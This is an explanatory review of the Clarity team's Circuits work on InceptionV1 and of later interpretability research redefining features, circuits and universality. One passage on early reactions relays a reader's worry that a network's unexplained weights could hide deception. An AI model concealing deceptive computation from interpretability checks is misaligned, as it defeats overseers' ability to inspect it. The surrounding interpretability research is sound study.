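# The influence of OpenAI's Clarity team on mechanistic interpretability

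## What the Clarity team claimed in the Circuits articles

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Much of its vocabulary comes from the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles that the online journal Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. The Clarity team, the interpretability group at the AI company OpenAI, wrote most of them. Chris Olah led the group until December 2020, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). His colleagues included Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov. The team says the work began in 2018, when Olah first tried to explain single neurons by the weights that feed into them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the thread with three general claims about neural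 networks. Later researchers have kept, redefined, tested or rejected each of them.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of many simple units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. In the network that the team studied, a negative total then becomes zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … has the activation

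a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant. Neurons sit in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. Nobody writes the weights by hand: a training procedure adjusts them, a little at a time, until the network's answers fit a large set of labelled examples.

The team concentrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It was trained only to label whole pictures correctly, not to develop neurons that detect curves or wheels. Researchers had often inspected the weights of a network's first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels. In deeper layers, a weight connects two neurons whose roles are unknown, so its value means little on its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah compared neurons to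 the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. The team's order of work follows from this comparison. As Olah explained in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the first step is to find out what all the neurons respond to, and the second is to read the weights that connect them.

Most research on image networks had a different aim. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", the dominant method was the saliency map, and Olah coined the term to set his approach apart from such maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels of one image that matter most to the network's answer. The simplest kind computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a label such as "bird" would change if the pixel value x changed slightly. The map may show that the bird's outline mattered, but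 not what the network computed from the outline.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also gave reason to doubt that some of these maps depended on the network at all. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, so the result counted against particular methods rather than saliency maps in general. It also showed that judging maps by eye can be misleading, which was awkward for the Clarity team because much of its evidence consisted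 of pictures.

### The three claims

The first claim of *Zoom In* is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. The article's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which is a single number that the network computes from the image. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer. If the vector **a** lists the layer's activations and **v** lists the weights, the value of the feature is **v** · **a**. Often **v** picks out just one neuron, and the team mostly studied single neurons. Any weighted sum would count as a feature under this definition, so the more substantive claim by Olah and colleagues is that features are typically *meaningful*, which means that they respond to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

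The second claim is that researchers can study circuits as rigorously as they study features. A circuit is "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features and the weights between them. The link between two single neurons in neighbouring layers is the weight between them. The link between two directions **n₁** and **n₂** is the product **n₁**W**n₂**ᵀ, where W is the table of all weights between the two layers. The circuits in the article are small, often with fewer than a dozen features.

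The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The team had little evidence for this and described what they had as anecdotal. They thought circuits research could continue even if the claim proved false, but researchers would then have to pick a few important networks and study each one from scratch.

"Zoom In" calls all three claims speculative. It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Two of these survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper argues that bold claims are worth making despite that risk. It does not present its first and third claims as wholly new, since other researchers had already reported neurons that respond to particular objects, and earlier work on "convergent learning" had compared what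 separate networks learn. Sceptical researchers had also argued that image networks rely mainly on texture and that neurons that look meaningful had been misread.

### The curve detectors

The team chose curve detectors as a modest case to persuade the sceptics. Nearly everyone accepted that early neurons detect edges, but many doubted that later ones detect ears or faces, and curves lie between the two in complexity. InceptionV1 has ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and the team treated them as a family that together covers the full circle.

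*Zoom In* offers seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves, and four of them involve only images and activations. The first is feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a curve, and *Zoom In* treats this as evidence of causation rather than just correlation, because the procedure adds only what raises the activation. Second, the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Third, artificial drawings of curves produce strong responses near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not. Fourth, when the researchers rotated a photograph that activates one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing as its neighbour in the family began to fire.

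The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. The connections into the neuron form a recognisable procedure for finding curves. The neurons in later layers that use its output detect shapes with curves, such as circles and spirals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also set the weights of an empty network by hand, following their own account of the procedure. They reported in *Curve Circuits* that the resulting artificial detectors approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This seems the most demanding of the seven tests, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working detectors.

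The connection between two curve detectors shows how the team read weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. A curve detector in mixed3b therefore receives the activations of a simpler, earlier curve detector at 25 neighbouring positions, through a 5×5 grid of weights. Each activation is multiplied by its weight, and the products are added together. When the team plotted the grid for two detectors of the same orientation, the large positive weights lay along an arc in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around it. The sum is largest when the earlier detector fires all along that arc. Olah and colleagues described this as looking for "tangent curves", because at each point of a large curve, the later neuron is excited by a small curve that runs in a similar direction. For an earlier detector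 of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the neuron. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detectors. The team acknowledged that this reading simplifies the network, since the grid multiplies together two successive steps and ignores a point between them at which negative values become zero.

A second article, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), tested the case in a study that took months instead of the expected week. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of the opposing orientation and unrelated images. For the one neuron examined this way, strong activations were associated with curves. But weak activations are far more common, and most images labelled as curves appeared to activate the neuron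 weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When they weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's average output. These results support the label "curve detector" for strong activations but leave much of the weak activity unexplained.

The same article reports other flaws. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also don't cover the full circle of orientations, though other neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined this part of the network with newer tools.

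Besides curve detectors, the team found neurons that nobody had predicted, called high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smoothness on the other, and seem to help locate the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Across several higher layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later set of neurons responds to heads facing either way.

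### Neurons with several meanings

The team found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and called these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of this neuron shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no property common to all of them. The team considered polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to its research programme.

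Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 5 × 5 = 25 possible relations between those meanings. A researcher who sees a large positive weight cannot tell whether it reflects a relation involving cats, cars or something else.

The article's main clue to why training produces such neurons is a car detector in the layer mixed4c. It responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and to nothing unrelated. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than going to another clean car detector as one would expect. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixture can hardly come from an inability to tell cars from dogs.

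The team named this arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still recover which was present, so the car needs no neuron of its own. In 2020 this was a conjecture based on one example. The team had no remedy yet, but hoped to "unfold" a network into one with purer neurons, or to train networks that never mix features this way.

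Olah estimated in the 2020 talk that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

### Interpretability as a natural science

The team wrote that interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, because its researchers did not agree on what to study or what counted as a result. Some wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making claims about it that observation could refute.

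Circuits suit this standard because they are small. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. In the talk, Olah gave the example of removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, after which the network misclassified animals that face right. A saliency map does not allow a comparable prediction about changing a particular weight.

The drawback of this approach is its narrow scope. A true statement about a dozen neurons does not establish what a whole network will do, and the article offered only the hope that enough small statements would add up to large ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Olah said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers), at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

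### First reactions

Outsiders could take part in the thread through an open chat channel, which had more than 300 members in 2020 and more than 600 by January 2021. Only about 20 of them were active at the time of Olah's talk. AI safety researchers received the thread warmly. Evan Hubinger recommended the article *Zoom In* in a post of the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for that community, and valued the three claims as a foundation for other researchers to build on.

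One reader there also worried that researchers might learn to give plausible explanations for 95% of a network's weights while the remaining 5% hid something dangerous, such as deception. A reply suggested testing this by rebuilding the understood part on its own and measuring how much performance is lost.

Another commenter, who had not yet read the article, pointed to networks with residual connections, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This makes very deep networks practical. To the commenter, the success of these networks suggested a continuous "massaging" of the data more than a sequence of steps a person could follow. The article partly answers this, since the team had seen both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50, a residual network. But those are early, simple features, and the circuits that *Zoom In* traces weight by weight all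 come from InceptionV1, which has no residual connections.

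## How later researchers redefined features and circuits

### From neurons to learned directions

The Clarity team mostly studied single neurons, which are the easiest directions to find, but superposition makes this approach unreliable. The car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons still has a direction, but no single neuron isolates it. To find it, a researcher would have to know which of infinitely many weighted sums of neurons to inspect.

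A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions automatically. It relies on an assumption about the data: a layer may represent thousands of features, but only a few of them are present in any one input. Each list of activations should then be a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, the dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to small language models. Their autoencoder takes in a list of activations **x** and computes a code **c**:

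**c** = max(0, M**x** + **b**).

It then rebuilds the activations from the code:

**x̂** = c₁**f**₁ + c₂**f**₂ + …

Each **f** is a direction in the dictionary (a row of the table M), and each entry of **c** gives the strength of one direction in this input. Training adjusts M and **b** to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the code's entries, with a weight α chosen by the researcher. Without the penalty, many dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, and their directions need not mean anything. The penalty makes training favour dictionaries that can reconstruct each input from only a few directions. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise have reduced the penalty by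 making the directions longer and the entries smaller. Another version replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, kept the 32 largest entries for each input and set the rest to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether their learned directions, or features, meant anything by having a language model describe each one from sample texts and then use the description to predict its activations on other texts. On average, the features scored better than single neurons and directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Scores also varied widely within one dictionary. A feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object"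 scored −0.11, so its description was useless for prediction. Ablation gave more direct evidence for some features. Removing a feature that activates on apostrophes mainly lowered the score that the model under study gave to "s" as the next piece of text, as in "let's".

### The curve detectors revisited

InceptionV1 was useful for testing sparse autoencoders because the Clarity team had already documented some of the features they should find. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the resulting features with drawn curves, as the team had tested neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons. Others responded to curve orientations that fell between those the neurons detected. The autoencoders had no information about curves, so the match supports the team's original account. The team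 had missed the additional detectors because it surveyed single neurons, and these detectors existed only as combinations of neurons.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, two ordinary curve detectors and one that, like the neuron, responded to two orientations. Gorton suspected that this double feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. The double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, which supports the suspicion but also means that the features found depend partly on the size of the penalty. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and offered examples rather than a systematic count.

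In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata of the original team, proposed a different reading in *Structuring Sparsity*. They argue that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous representation. The orientation of a curve varies smoothly around a circle, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only separate directions, so it needs one for each slice of the circle.

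In a simplified case, a layer might represent a curve at angle θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which give a point on a circle. A neuron tuned to 30° could then compute max(0, cos(θ − 30°)), because cos(θ − 30°) is a weighted sum of those two numbers. Ten neurons tuned to ten angles would look like ten features, but they would all be computed from the same two numbers.

Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the dictionary's directions into blocks and limited the number of active blocks instead of the number of active entries. Entries within an active block can vary freely. The overall size of the block's activity indicates that a curve is present, and the mix of entries indicates its orientation. In InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As the researchers rotated a drawn curve through 360°, the block's activity traced a closed path, which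 they broke down into waves. Waves with one, two and three cycles per rotation accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

The two-cycle wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some neurons the Clarity team catalogued repeat their response every half turn. On Gorton's account, a neuron that responds to two orientations mixes two features, but on the newer account it may be responding to one component of a single feature.

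The evidence for the continuous account is good but incomplete. The researchers present it as a hypothesis, and they note that enough waves can describe any pattern, so they compared their result with a random baseline. In a test on artificial data, their blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each hidden shape, against about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, they had generated the data from the same model that blocks assume. A compression test on DINOv3, a newer image network, provides stronger evidence. Blocks of two to four dimensions described the network's activations in fewer bits than single directions did.

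If Fel and colleagues are right, the first claim of *Zoom In* is only partly correct. The curve detectors do respond to curves, and each one is a direction. But the fundamental unit would be a small region of several dimensions, so its value could not be the single number that the 2020 definition required. The network would also have no definite number of curve detectors, since the count would depend on how finely a method divides the circle. The team's habit of treating the ten neurons as a family now looks more accurate than its formal definition.

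### From weights to interventions

The Clarity team defined the connections in a circuit as the weights between features in adjacent layers. Bozoukov kept this definition but used sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. One circuit in the later layers of InceptionV1 runs from features for animals that face left or right, through a feature for animal faces, to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs. But most researchers changed the definition because they had turned to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

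A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Attention heads and MLP blocks read these lists and add their output to them. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP blocks are layers of ordinary neurons that process each token's list separately. Because the lists carry each component's output forward, it can affect any later component, so a circuit can skip layers.

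The best-known example is the circuit behind induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, studied at the AI company Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the likely next word is "sat". An attention head in an early layer adds to each token's list a record of the token before it, so the list for "sat" includes a record of "cat". At the final "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, gives most weight to "sat" because its record matches "cat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

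In small models, researchers could read this mechanism from the weights. In large models that was much harder, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next. The team examined 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP blocks, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which here means that the model predicts better as the text gets longer. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational. Identifying an induction head in a large model therefore describes what the head does but not how its weights do it, which the work on curve circuits had aimed to explain.

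Later researchers located circuits by intervening on activations. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a technique called activation patching, researchers run the model on this sentence and on a version with a name changed, then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes, the component matters. The circuit consists of the components or connections that matter most, and automated methods now search for it by removing connections one at a time or by estimating their effects from gradients. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task, and they accept that the result depends on the method. A circuit in this sense shows where a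 computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what the computation is.

In 2025 another group at Anthropic, again including Olah, went back to treating features as the parts of a circuit. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces the model's MLP neurons with learned sparse features and graphs how those features influence one another as the model answers a single prompt. The graph is easier to read than a list of components, but it covers only that prompt, and its accuracy depends on how well the learned features approximate the original neurons.

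### Training networks to have readable circuits

The second limit was one reason researchers at OpenAI tried a different approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect researchers' choice of features. They instead trained transformers to be readable from the start, which is close to an option Olah and colleagues raised in 2020.

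After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A model whose neurons have so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many of them. The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks in Python. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

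One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to either kind of quotation mark, while another activates positively on double marks and negatively on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this explanation covers only part of what they do.

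Gao and colleagues tested another circuit in a way the Clarity team had asked for, by using their explanation of it to predict something new. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

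They worked through only three tasks by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader support, finding that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This comes close to the original ambition of reading a network from its weights. However, sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues doubt these models will ever match the most capable systems, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways forward, extracting sparse circuits from existing models and finding more efficient training methods.

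### Does a task have one circuit?

Researchers usually judge a circuit in an ordinary language model by whether the model fails without it and whether the circuit works alone. Three studies from 2026 show that a circuit can do well on such tests and still be a poor description of how the model performs a task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same parts of a model recur across examples of a task and whether those parts are specific to that task. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

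When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, this gap rose to 29.4 points, but the task's circuit covered a median of just 3.9% of each example's circuit. Large components recur because nearly every task needs them, while the important neurons change from one example to the next.

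Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder features in only one model, where the features behaved much like neurons and recurred only slightly more often. The circuits they found also depended heavily on how they estimated importance. Two estimation methods produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks. The contrast between components and neurons held under both methods.

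A task may also be too broad a category to have one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and looked for a circuit for each version in three models. They then paired related versions and tested each circuit on the other version in its pair. Both circuits worked in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7. They measured faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. One circuit came from prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about the first object. It scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

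The same researchers showed that the standard procedure can conceal this variety, because a circuit can have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found using both sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks. Most of its connections came from one or other of the specialised circuits.

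Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. Their task required the model to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, and they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency groups shared about 37% of their combined connections on average. But repeated searches within one group produced circuits that shared only about 39%, so most of the apparent difference was noise in the search.

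The circuits also functioned similarly. Connections that appeared for only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81–97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

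This weakens studies that compare only the wiring of circuits, but it does not explain the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because those were failures in performance rather than differences in wiring. The two studies also changed their prompts in different ways, and changing which object a prompt asks about alters the problem more than replacing common words with rare ones does. The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, and all nine of its pairs of circuits worked in both directions.

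## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

### What the Clarity team had to go on

The third claim of *Zoom In*, universality, is that a circuit found in one model will often turn up in others. Olah and colleagues pointed out that, otherwise, researchers would have to study each important network from scratch. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new network. The team also allowed for cases in between, where only some lessons transfer.

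Earlier work on "convergent learning" compared networks that started from different random weights, with mixed results according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). In 2016 Li and colleagues found that networks learn the same small subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. For example, two neurons in one network might represent x and y, while two in another represent x + y and x − y. Both pairs carry the same information, but no single neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. Some researchers reported very low similarity between networks, while others found that they could join parts of two networks through a linear map with little loss of performance.

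The Clarity team found this work suggestive but not decisive, because neurons can be correlated without detecting the same thing. In the team's example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector both respond to most photographs of dogs, so their activations would be highly correlated across a typical image collection. But a fur rug should activate only the first. To establish universality, the team wanted researchers to characterise a feature thoroughly, show that it forms in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features.

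The team had not done this itself. It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A few low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues left open whether such features were "the exception or the rule".

### One algorithm, different features

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the claim on tasks simple enough that they could work out everything a network had learned. Each task used a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and so do the reorderings of five objects, combined by doing one after the other. The network received two elements, a and b, and had to name their combination.

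The algorithm that the researchers found is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. The network uses a whole number k, called a frequency, and places each hour a on a circle at the angle 2πka/12. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle. From the values for a and b it can compute those for a + b, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar rule holds for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score

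2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12).

With a = 7 and b = 8, the correct answer c = 3 makes a + b − c equal to 12. The angle is then a whole number of turns, and the score is 2, the highest possible value, whatever k is. The scores of wrong answers depend on k:

| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Score with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1 | −1.73 |
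| 9 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

A network that uses k = 1 and one that uses k = 5 both give 3 the highest score, but the first gives 4 a high score and the second gives it a low one. They use the same algorithm with different features. The frequency k = 2 gives 3 and 9 the same score, so a network that uses it needs another frequency to tell them apart. Adding up the scores from several frequencies helps in general, because they all give the correct answer their highest score but differ in how they score other answers.

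For other groups, matrices replace points on a circle. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every finite group has a limited list of basic, or irreducible, representations that combine to form all the others. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. On the clock, each ρ(a) is a rotation matrix, and the trace gives the cosine score above.

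Chughtai and colleagues first checked this account in one network trained on the 120 reorderings of five objects. The network used two representations. The "sign" representation records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible answers. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices and identifies the answer uniquely. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Ablating the standard representation of ab in the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the parts the algorithm does not use made no difference.

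The researchers then trained networks on seven groups: addition on clocks with 113 and 118 hours, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and three groups of reorderings. For each group, they trained a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer, each with four random seeds, which set the starting weights. All the networks used the algorithm, but the representations they used varied between seeds, even when the architecture and training data were identical.

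To see how much the learned representations varied, Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. No simple rule predicted which ones a network would learn. The networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that performs better for a given total size of weights. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks despite having more parameters.

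The study distinguished two versions of universality. Under *weak universality*, networks share underlying principles or a family of algorithms, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Under *strong universality*, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported the weak version and counted against the strong one. Understanding one network would therefore not be enough to understand another in detail, although the list of representations could still serve as a periodic table, with each network using a few of its entries.

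It is unclear how far this carries over to language or vision, where nobody has a complete list of possible features. Even weak universality can fail on simple tasks. Gurnee and colleagues cite two 2023 studies showing that more than one algorithm can perform the same toy task.

### Neurons shared by language models

Some components do recur in language models, and induction heads are the best-known example. Gurnee and colleagues asked how common such matches are among single neurons. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, using activations on 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons, which carry much the same information but no longer correspond to single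 neurons. If r(i, j) is the correlation between neurons i and j, and r′(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and mixture j, the neuron's excess correlation is the average over the other copies of

maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxⱼ r′(i, j).

The researchers called a neuron universal if this value exceeded 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

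Most of these few neurons had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and one to medical text. Another made the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Universal neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. Their closest matches in the other copies also tended to be at a similar depth.

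The low percentages are striking because the researchers made the test as favourable as they could, using models with the same architecture and training data. Models that differ more would probably share fewer neurons. But because of superposition, a feature could be present in all five models without having its own neuron in any of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence against universal neurons than against universal features.

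Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same method to follow five copies of the small GPT-2 through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and at 300,000 steps it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

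Nandan and colleagues also ablated the universal neurons and found that this changed the models' predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. They report that ablating all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, the second result means a model can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, and the paper does not give the number of neurons removed in each condition, so the experiment is better evidence that universal neurons matter than that the others do not.

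### Features that match after a rotation

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare features that have no neuron of their own. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that used them and found significant similarity between the features of different language models. But the autoencoders are unstable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different seeds. Frequent features with clear meanings are more stable than rare ones. Because two autoencoders trained on one model can differ this much, a mismatch between two models' features may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

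A second difficulty is that the residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token, has no natural axes. Suppose one model marks plural nouns along the direction (1, 0) and another marks them along (0, 1). Both encodings work equally well, but a detector built for the first model would not detect plurals in the second. MLP layers do have natural axes, their individual neurons, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. That is why Gurnee and colleagues could compare neurons directly.

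McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that independently trained transformers of the same architecture differ mainly by a rotation of these coordinates. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters, and several much smaller transformers trained to track nested brackets. An autoencoder trained on one copy usually failed on another, often reconstructing its activations less accurately than a constant average would. McCann then took the two models' activations on the same text, A₁ and A₂, and found the rotation R that makes

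‖A₂R − A₁‖

as small as possible. After this correction, the first model's autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance in the second Pythia model's activations. McCann concludes that features are universal only up to a rotation, and that researchers could carry a feature from one model to another with a single matrix multiplication.

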